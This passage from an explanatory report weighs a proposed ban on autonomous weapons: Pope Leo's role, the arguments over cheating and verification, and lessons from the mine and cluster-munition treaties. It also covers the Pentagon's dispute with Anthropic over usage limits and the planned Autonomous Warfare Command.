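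### Did the Pope change anyone's mind?

Nothing in these accounts suggests that Leo's words influenced a delegation. ABC News mentions him only among those who had urged quick action, and neither JURIST nor The New Indian Express mentions him in reporting the outcome. The parties took a concrete step by agreeing to draft a text, but they did not clearly do what he had asked, because the draft may not contain a ban.

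The order of events also makes a large effect of the speech unlikely. Support for negotiations had already reached a record in September, and the 50 states behind the Irish plan had declared their support before the speech. Brazil and Ireland were also already leading the push in September, which weakens the case for a quieter papal influence, even though six of the seven leading countries (all but New Zealand) are historically Catholic.

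Diplomats rarely say publicly that a papal speech changed their instructions, so this one may have helped in ways that nobody reported. For example, it could have encouraged a hesitant government to join the 98. But Russia and the United States, the governments Leo most needed to persuade, were still making much the same case against a binding treaty as they had in 2020.

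## Would a ban work, and what could be done without one?

Governments and military officers who oppose a binding treaty make four main arguments: that the law of war already covers autonomous weapons, that combat leaves no time or radio link for a human decision, that rivals would cheat, and that nobody could catch them because the forbidden part is software. The argument about existing law is the weakest. The argument about cheating is the hardest to answer, and earlier bans offer only partial reassurance.

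### Is existing law enough?

Opponents of a treaty point out that the law of war binds the people who use a weapon, however the weapon works. A commander who launches a drone that cannot tell soldiers from farmers breaks the existing duty of distinction. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions also requires its parties to review each new weapon before adopting it. The United States never joined that agreement but reviews weapons under its own policy. On this view, a new treaty would not be worth having because it would either repeat the existing rules or forbid weapons that comply with them.

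Most governments at the November conference replied that the laws of war were not designed for automated targeting decisions, JURIST reports. Proportionality, for example, assumes that somebody weighs the expected harm of an attack, but the law does not settle how far in advance they may do so. National weapons reviews do not fill this gap, because the government that wants the weapon conducts the review, usually in secret, and decides for itself how much human judgment is enough.

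Governments have also banned weapons that an army could use lawfully. Mines in a fenced and marked field with no civilians nearby can comply with the duty of distinction. Most states banned them anyway, because mines tend to outlast the fences and the wars. But if the Geneva experts produce a text that only restates the duty to obey the law of war, Russia will be right that it adds nothing.

### No time and no link

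Suppose 200 drones reach a military base within two minutes. The defenders have an average of 0.6 seconds for each, and no officer can approve shots at that rate. If the defenders also jam the drones' radio links, the attackers' pilots cannot approve strikes either.

Defending the base is the easier case for supporters of a ban, because the drones carry nobody and Leo's rule would let an automatic gun shoot them down. It is harder to attack soldiers or occupied vehicles under a ban while the enemy is jamming. Pilots can still mark a target before the link fails, as Ukrainian pilots do, or steer the drone through a thin fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind it. Jammers cannot affect the cable, but it limits the drone's range and can snag. Engineers can also program a drone to turn back when it loses contact.

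An army that relies on these options would sometimes lose lives it could otherwise have saved, and supporters of a ban should admit this. In a hypothetical attack, jamming cuts off 60 of 100 drones before their pilots have found a target, and ten of the 60 would have destroyed an enemy vehicle if left to search alone. An army that obeys the ban leaves those ten vehicles in the battle, and their crews may go on to kill its soldiers. Leo seems to accept this, but the defence minister of an invaded country might not. The objection therefore still stands, though it applies to far fewer cases than the claim that modern war has no room for human decisions.

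### What would a cheat gain?

Governments have reason to fear cheating. A country that honoured the ban could discover on the first day of a war that its enemy had not. The enemy could own the same drones as everyone else and install the forbidden software the night before, without needing a secret factory.

Leo's answer is mainly moral. Cusimano Love explains that he rejects the school of foreign policy which holds that states should arm because conflict is inevitable. In the encyclical, he also calls it "erroneous" to believe that security requires nuclear deterrence. Even readers who agree with him still need to know what to do about a neighbour who signs a treaty and breaks it.

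A more practical reply is that an army that secretly broke the ban might gain less than people fear. Other armies would still have piloted drones, so its advantage would be only the difference between a drone with a pilot and one without. It would also have to train with the weapon before relying on it, and every engineer and operator who knew about the secret software could reveal it.

How much this helps depends on the chance of detection. Suppose a government values the secret software at 10 units and expects to lose 40 from sanctions and from rivals copying it if others find out. On average, the government gains by cheating whenever the chance of detection is below 25%. If heavy jamming raises the software's value to 30, the chance must reach 75% to deter the same government. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a ban is most likely to fail where autonomy is most useful.

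### How inspectors might check

Inspectors cannot count autonomous weapons as they count missiles, since a piloted drone and an autonomous one can look identical. Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, two physicists who campaign for a ban, suggested checking the use of weapons instead. A system along the lines of their *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013) could work like this:

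1. For each attack, the control station records what the operator saw, what the operator ordered and when.
2. A computer turns the record into a short code, called a hash. Changing a single pixel of the video would produce a different code.
3. The army promptly sends the code to an international body. The code reveals nothing about the attack, so the army keeps its secrets.
4. If another government later alleges that a machine chose the target, the body asks for the full record of that attack and recalculates the code. If the two codes match, nobody has altered the record since the army sent the code.

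The records would also help with software that only proposes targets. If an officer approved a name after 20 seconds, the recorded times would show it, and the army could not quietly change that to 20 minutes a year later.

Inspectors could also examine procedures by visiting control stations, reading training manuals, watching exercises and counting operators. If a unit has 20 operators and each attack needs five minutes of an operator's attention, the unit can direct at most 240 attacks an hour. If it practises launching 1,000 an hour with the same staff, it is planning to let the machines choose, even if its manual says otherwise.

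Neither method would catch everything. The hash proves that a record has not changed, but not that it was true to begin with. An army could fake an operator's command before the hash is calculated, or leave an attack out of the records altogether. Investigators might notice the omission if they found wreckage that matched no record, but a battlefield may contain thousands of wrecked drones. Inspectors who approve a drone's software cannot know what an engineer will install later, and they would not reach an armed group that builds drones from shop-bought parts.

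Verification would therefore work better against routine use by a large army than against preparations for a sudden war. Routine use is worth catching because it would probably involve far more attacks, but verification will not reassure a government that mainly fears a surprise on the first day of a war.

### What happened to earlier bans

Supporters can point out that states have adopted several weapons bans without this kind of inspection. The protocol on blinding lasers has no verification system. The treaties on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions rely mostly on members' annual reports and on questions from other members.

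| Treaty | What it bans | Who joined | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers (1995) | Using or transferring lasers designed to blind people permanently | More than 100 states, including the United States, Russia and China | No confirmed use of the banned weapons in battle |
| Anti-personnel mines (1997) | Using, making, storing or transferring mines that a person sets off | More than 160 states, but not the United States, Russia or China; five have left | Members destroyed over 55 million stored mines, but new use continues |
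| Cluster munitions (2008) | Using, making, storing or transferring most weapons that scatter small bombs | More than 110 states, but not the United States, Russia or China; one has left | Members destroyed the stocks they had declared, but both sides used the weapons in Ukraine |

The ban on blinding lasers has the best record, but it also required armies to give up the least. Norinco, a Chinese state arms company, was already offering such a laser for sale in 1995, but no major army depended on one. Under the protocol, armies could still use lasers to measure distance, guide bombs and temporarily dazzle people. Military powers probably joined, and the ban has probably held, because they had so little to give up.

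The treaty on mines required much more, and its results are mixed. Landmine Monitor, a yearly survey by campaigners, recorded about 9,000 casualties in 1999 and fewer than 4,000 in 2013, but the number has since risen. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) gives at least 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025, the most since 2020, and attributes part of the total to new use, production and acquisition of mines. According to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026), the count includes casualties from unexploded ordnance, and Myanmar's civil war and Syria drove the increase. Myanmar never joined the treaty, so its casualties reflect the ban's limited reach more than a failure among its members.

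Mine clearance also continues. *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026), from the mine-clearing charity MAG, reports that 163 square kilometres of land were cleared and 115,000 anti-personnel mines destroyed in 2025. Nobody knows how many people mines would have killed without a treaty, but destroying tens of millions of stored mines must have prevented some deaths.

### Why mines are the closest precedent

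Blinding lasers resemble autonomous weapons in timing, because governments acted before the lasers spread. Anti-personnel mines work much more like autonomous weapons. A soldier lays a mine and leaves, and it explodes when someone steps on it, so the soldier chooses the place but not the victim.

The mine treaty also makes the distinction that a ban on autonomous weapons would need. It covers mines designed to be set off by "the presence, proximity or contact of a person", but not those a soldier detonates after seeing who is there. The American Claymore mine is therefore banned when rigged with a tripwire but allowed when a soldier fires it with a switch. Governments wrote a rule for the Claymore without banning the object, and a drone whose software lets it attack either on an operator's command or on its own poses the same problem. The Red Cross proposal to forbid autonomous weapons triggered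 by people's presence uses almost the same idea.

The comparison with mines has limits. An autonomous weapon might be able to distinguish a soldier from a child, which a simple mine cannot do, and some defenders of these weapons expect them to kill fewer civilians than human soldiers do. Mine campaigners could also point to thousands of people who had lost limbs, while there is still little evidence of deaths from autonomous weapons. Officials also cannot count and destroy software as they can a stock of mines.

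The 2008 treaty on cluster munitions is a less comfortable precedent for the Vatican. It exempts some munitions with fewer than ten submunitions, if each submunition weighs more than four kilograms, detects and attacks a single target, and can destroy or deactivate itself. The German SMArt 155 artillery shell, for example, releases two submunitions that scan the ground as they fall and fire at a vehicle they recognise. The governments that wrote the treaty wanted to protect civilians, and they treated a munition's ability to find its own target as a reason to allow it. Leo's rule would seem to forbid the shell if the vehicle has a crew, unless a person who aims it at a small patch of ground counts as having chosen the target. A new treaty would have to settle this question, since several European armies own such shells.

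### The countries that left

Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have withdrawn from the mine treaty, and Lithuania has also left the cluster munitions treaty. All five border Russia, which belongs to neither treaty. After Russia invaded Ukraine, their governments concluded that they might need weapons their likely enemy had never given up. Ukraine announced in 2025 that it was suspending its obligations under the mine treaty, although the treaty has no provision for suspension.

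Archbishop Christophe-Zakhia El-Kassis, the Holy See's observer at the UN in New York, told a General Assembly committee that withdrawals from international weapons treaties "threaten decades of progress in humanitarian disarmament", according to Catholic Culture's *Holy See ‘deeply concerned’ by withdrawals from international weapons treaties*. Catholic Culture published the report on 31 October, the day after Leo encouraged steps toward a new ban.

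The five withdrawals from the mine treaty are the best evidence for the fear that a ban would restrain only one side. Russia had always been free to use mines, so the five governments did not need to suspect it of a secret violation. A ban on autonomous weapons that did not include Russia would put them in the same position, and drones may matter more to their defence than mines do. Still, more than 150 other states have stayed in the treaty. Many of them face no comparable threat, but some do.

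A new treaty could make leaving harder. Members can leave the mine treaty on six months' notice, but a country at war when the notice expires remains bound until the war ends. Drafters could require two years' notice, but that might discourage frontline states from joining.

### Treaties without Russia and the United States

Governments could negotiate a treaty outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Canada invited other states to negotiate a landmine treaty in October 1996, after CCW talks had produced only limited restrictions, and 122 states signed it 14 months later. Norway did much the same for cluster munitions. A group of willing states could start negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons next year, without the countries that refused to take part.

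The UN General Assembly offers a broader route, because no member has a veto there. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on a treaty regulating the arms trade. Its supporters took the text to the Assembly, which adopted it five days later by 154 votes to three. In December 2024, 166 states voted in the Assembly for a resolution arranging further talks on autonomous weapons, and only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against. But voting for talks commits a state to much less than promising to give up a weapon.

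In 2017, 122 states adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons at a conference that the UN General Assembly had set up, and the Holy See was among the first to join. No country with nuclear weapons has joined, and none has dismantled a warhead because of the treaty. A treaty on autonomous weapons could also attract many members but have little effect on the armies that matter most.

A ban might influence even countries that don't join it, as the mine treaty has. The United States never joined that treaty, but it made hardly any use of anti-personnel mines after 1991 and restricted their export for decades. The stigma the treaty attached to mines was probably one reason. That restraint weakened in 2024, when President Biden agreed to send such mines to Ukraine. Members of a new treaty could also refuse to sell parts for banned weapons or to host the weapons on their territory. That would inconvenience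 a large power, but it would hardly stop one that makes its own chips and sensors.

Russia and the United States would probably accept only a weak treaty. The Holy See wants a clear moral standard as well as fewer deaths, so a strong treaty seems the better choice for it, even if those two countries are not bound. Smaller countries threatened by a large neighbour have more reason to hesitate.

### What governments can do alone

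A government can restrict its own forces without other countries' agreement. It could refuse to buy weapons that target people, keep sealed records of each attack, or publish how often its officers reject false targets in tests. It could also set rules for software that suggests targets, which the Geneva talks may never cover. Rival countries can also make narrow promises to each other. In 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

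Governments can undo national rules as quickly as they make them. On 9 January 2026, defence secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum with a section headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". He ordered officials to include permission for "any lawful use" in every Pentagon contract for AI services. The order brought the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, one of its suppliers, to a head.

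### When a supplier refuses

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, under terms that forbade mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to remove all its restrictions, and Anthropic agreed to drop most but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. The most detailed account of these events is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

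Anthropic told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, given how grave a mistake could be. A sufficiently reliable model would remove that objection, but not Leo's.

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He called the company's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised them and that no supplier would have a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5pm on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. Amodei replied publicly that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree. On the 27th, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, and barred military contractors from doing any business with it. Both allowed up to six months for a transition. The war on Iran began the next day,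 when Claude was reportedly still part of the Maven targeting system.

The Pentagon used two laws to exclude Anthropic, so the company sued in two courts, with opposite results so far. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism, denied it a fair process and misused one of the laws. She found no evidence that Anthropic could sabotage a model already installed on military systems. She also stressed that the Pentagon could still choose another supplier. Her ruling therefore protects a company from retaliation for refusing, but does not require the Pentagon to accept the company's terms.

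The federal appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend the designation made under the other law, and upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September. According to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the majority held that balancing the risks of new technology was Hegseth's responsibility. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) described the ruling as a victory for Trump and the Pentagon. The designation remains in force, but on 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted on 20 November that the full court would probably agree to do so, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

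At the May hearing, two of the judges suggested that AI's unpredictability helped to justify the Pentagon's caution. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that one called the technology "a fundamental black box". That unpredictability is also a good reason not to let a model choose whom to kill. Lin noted that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other such model, presumably including those of the suppliers that accepted the government's terms.

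Catholic Moral Theologians and Ethicists (2026) filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the case, as did a group of OpenAI and Google employees. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) filed the only brief on the government's side in the Washington case. Its senior fellow Joel Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a company becoming part of military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations", because the public can remove elected leaders but not a supplier's executives.

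This is a serious argument, and some evidence supports it. A Pentagon official testified that Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the military would have to call the company in real time for an exception to its limits. No commander would want to depend on that call. But Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say over operations beyond its usage terms, and a buyer who dislikes a seller's terms can go elsewhere. Leo's own teaching gives Thayer some support. Cusimano Love quotes the encyclical's warning that more moral AI is not enough "if that morality is determined by a few", which applies whether a company acts from conscience or greed.

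One supplier's refusal does little to prevent autonomous weapons. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude or technically enforce its limits on that use, so it had to rely on the military to keep its word. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. A drone can also recognise people using software much smaller than a large language model. Refusal could have more effect if every leading developer insisted on the same limit, or if a law set it for all of them. Anthropic, a leading developer, did put on record in a federal court its view that its own model was not fit for use in autonomous weapons.

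### The Pentagon's new drone command

While these cases continue, the Pentagon is reorganising to use far more drones. On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. According to *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026), it would be the American military's 12th combatant command, alongside headquarters such as the one that ran the war on Iran.

Nine days after the Geneva conference ended, the officials setting up the Pentagon's Autonomous Warfare Command laid out their timetable in an internal memo obtained by Vincent (2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). They plan to consult Congress about the command's powers by the end of December, send the president a nominee for commander by 7 January, and have the command ready to begin operating by 1 October 2027. A new combatant command needs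 authorisation from Congress. If Congress passes no legislation, according to the memo, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

The command's approved mission is to build "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" quickly. An unmanned drone can still have a pilot, so the command, despite its name, does not prove that the United States will let machines choose whom to kill. The existing directive on human judgment also still applies until the Pentagon replaces it. But the plan depends on large numbers of cheap drones, and an army that buys drones faster than it trains pilots will be tempted to let each pilot supervise more of them than one person can check.

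If both timetables hold, the command will have been operating for about 15 months when the Geneva experts' mandate ends in December 2028. Under the memo, the armed services must also create careers in robotics, so by then thousands of people may have jobs that depend on these weapons, a constituency that blinding lasers never had.
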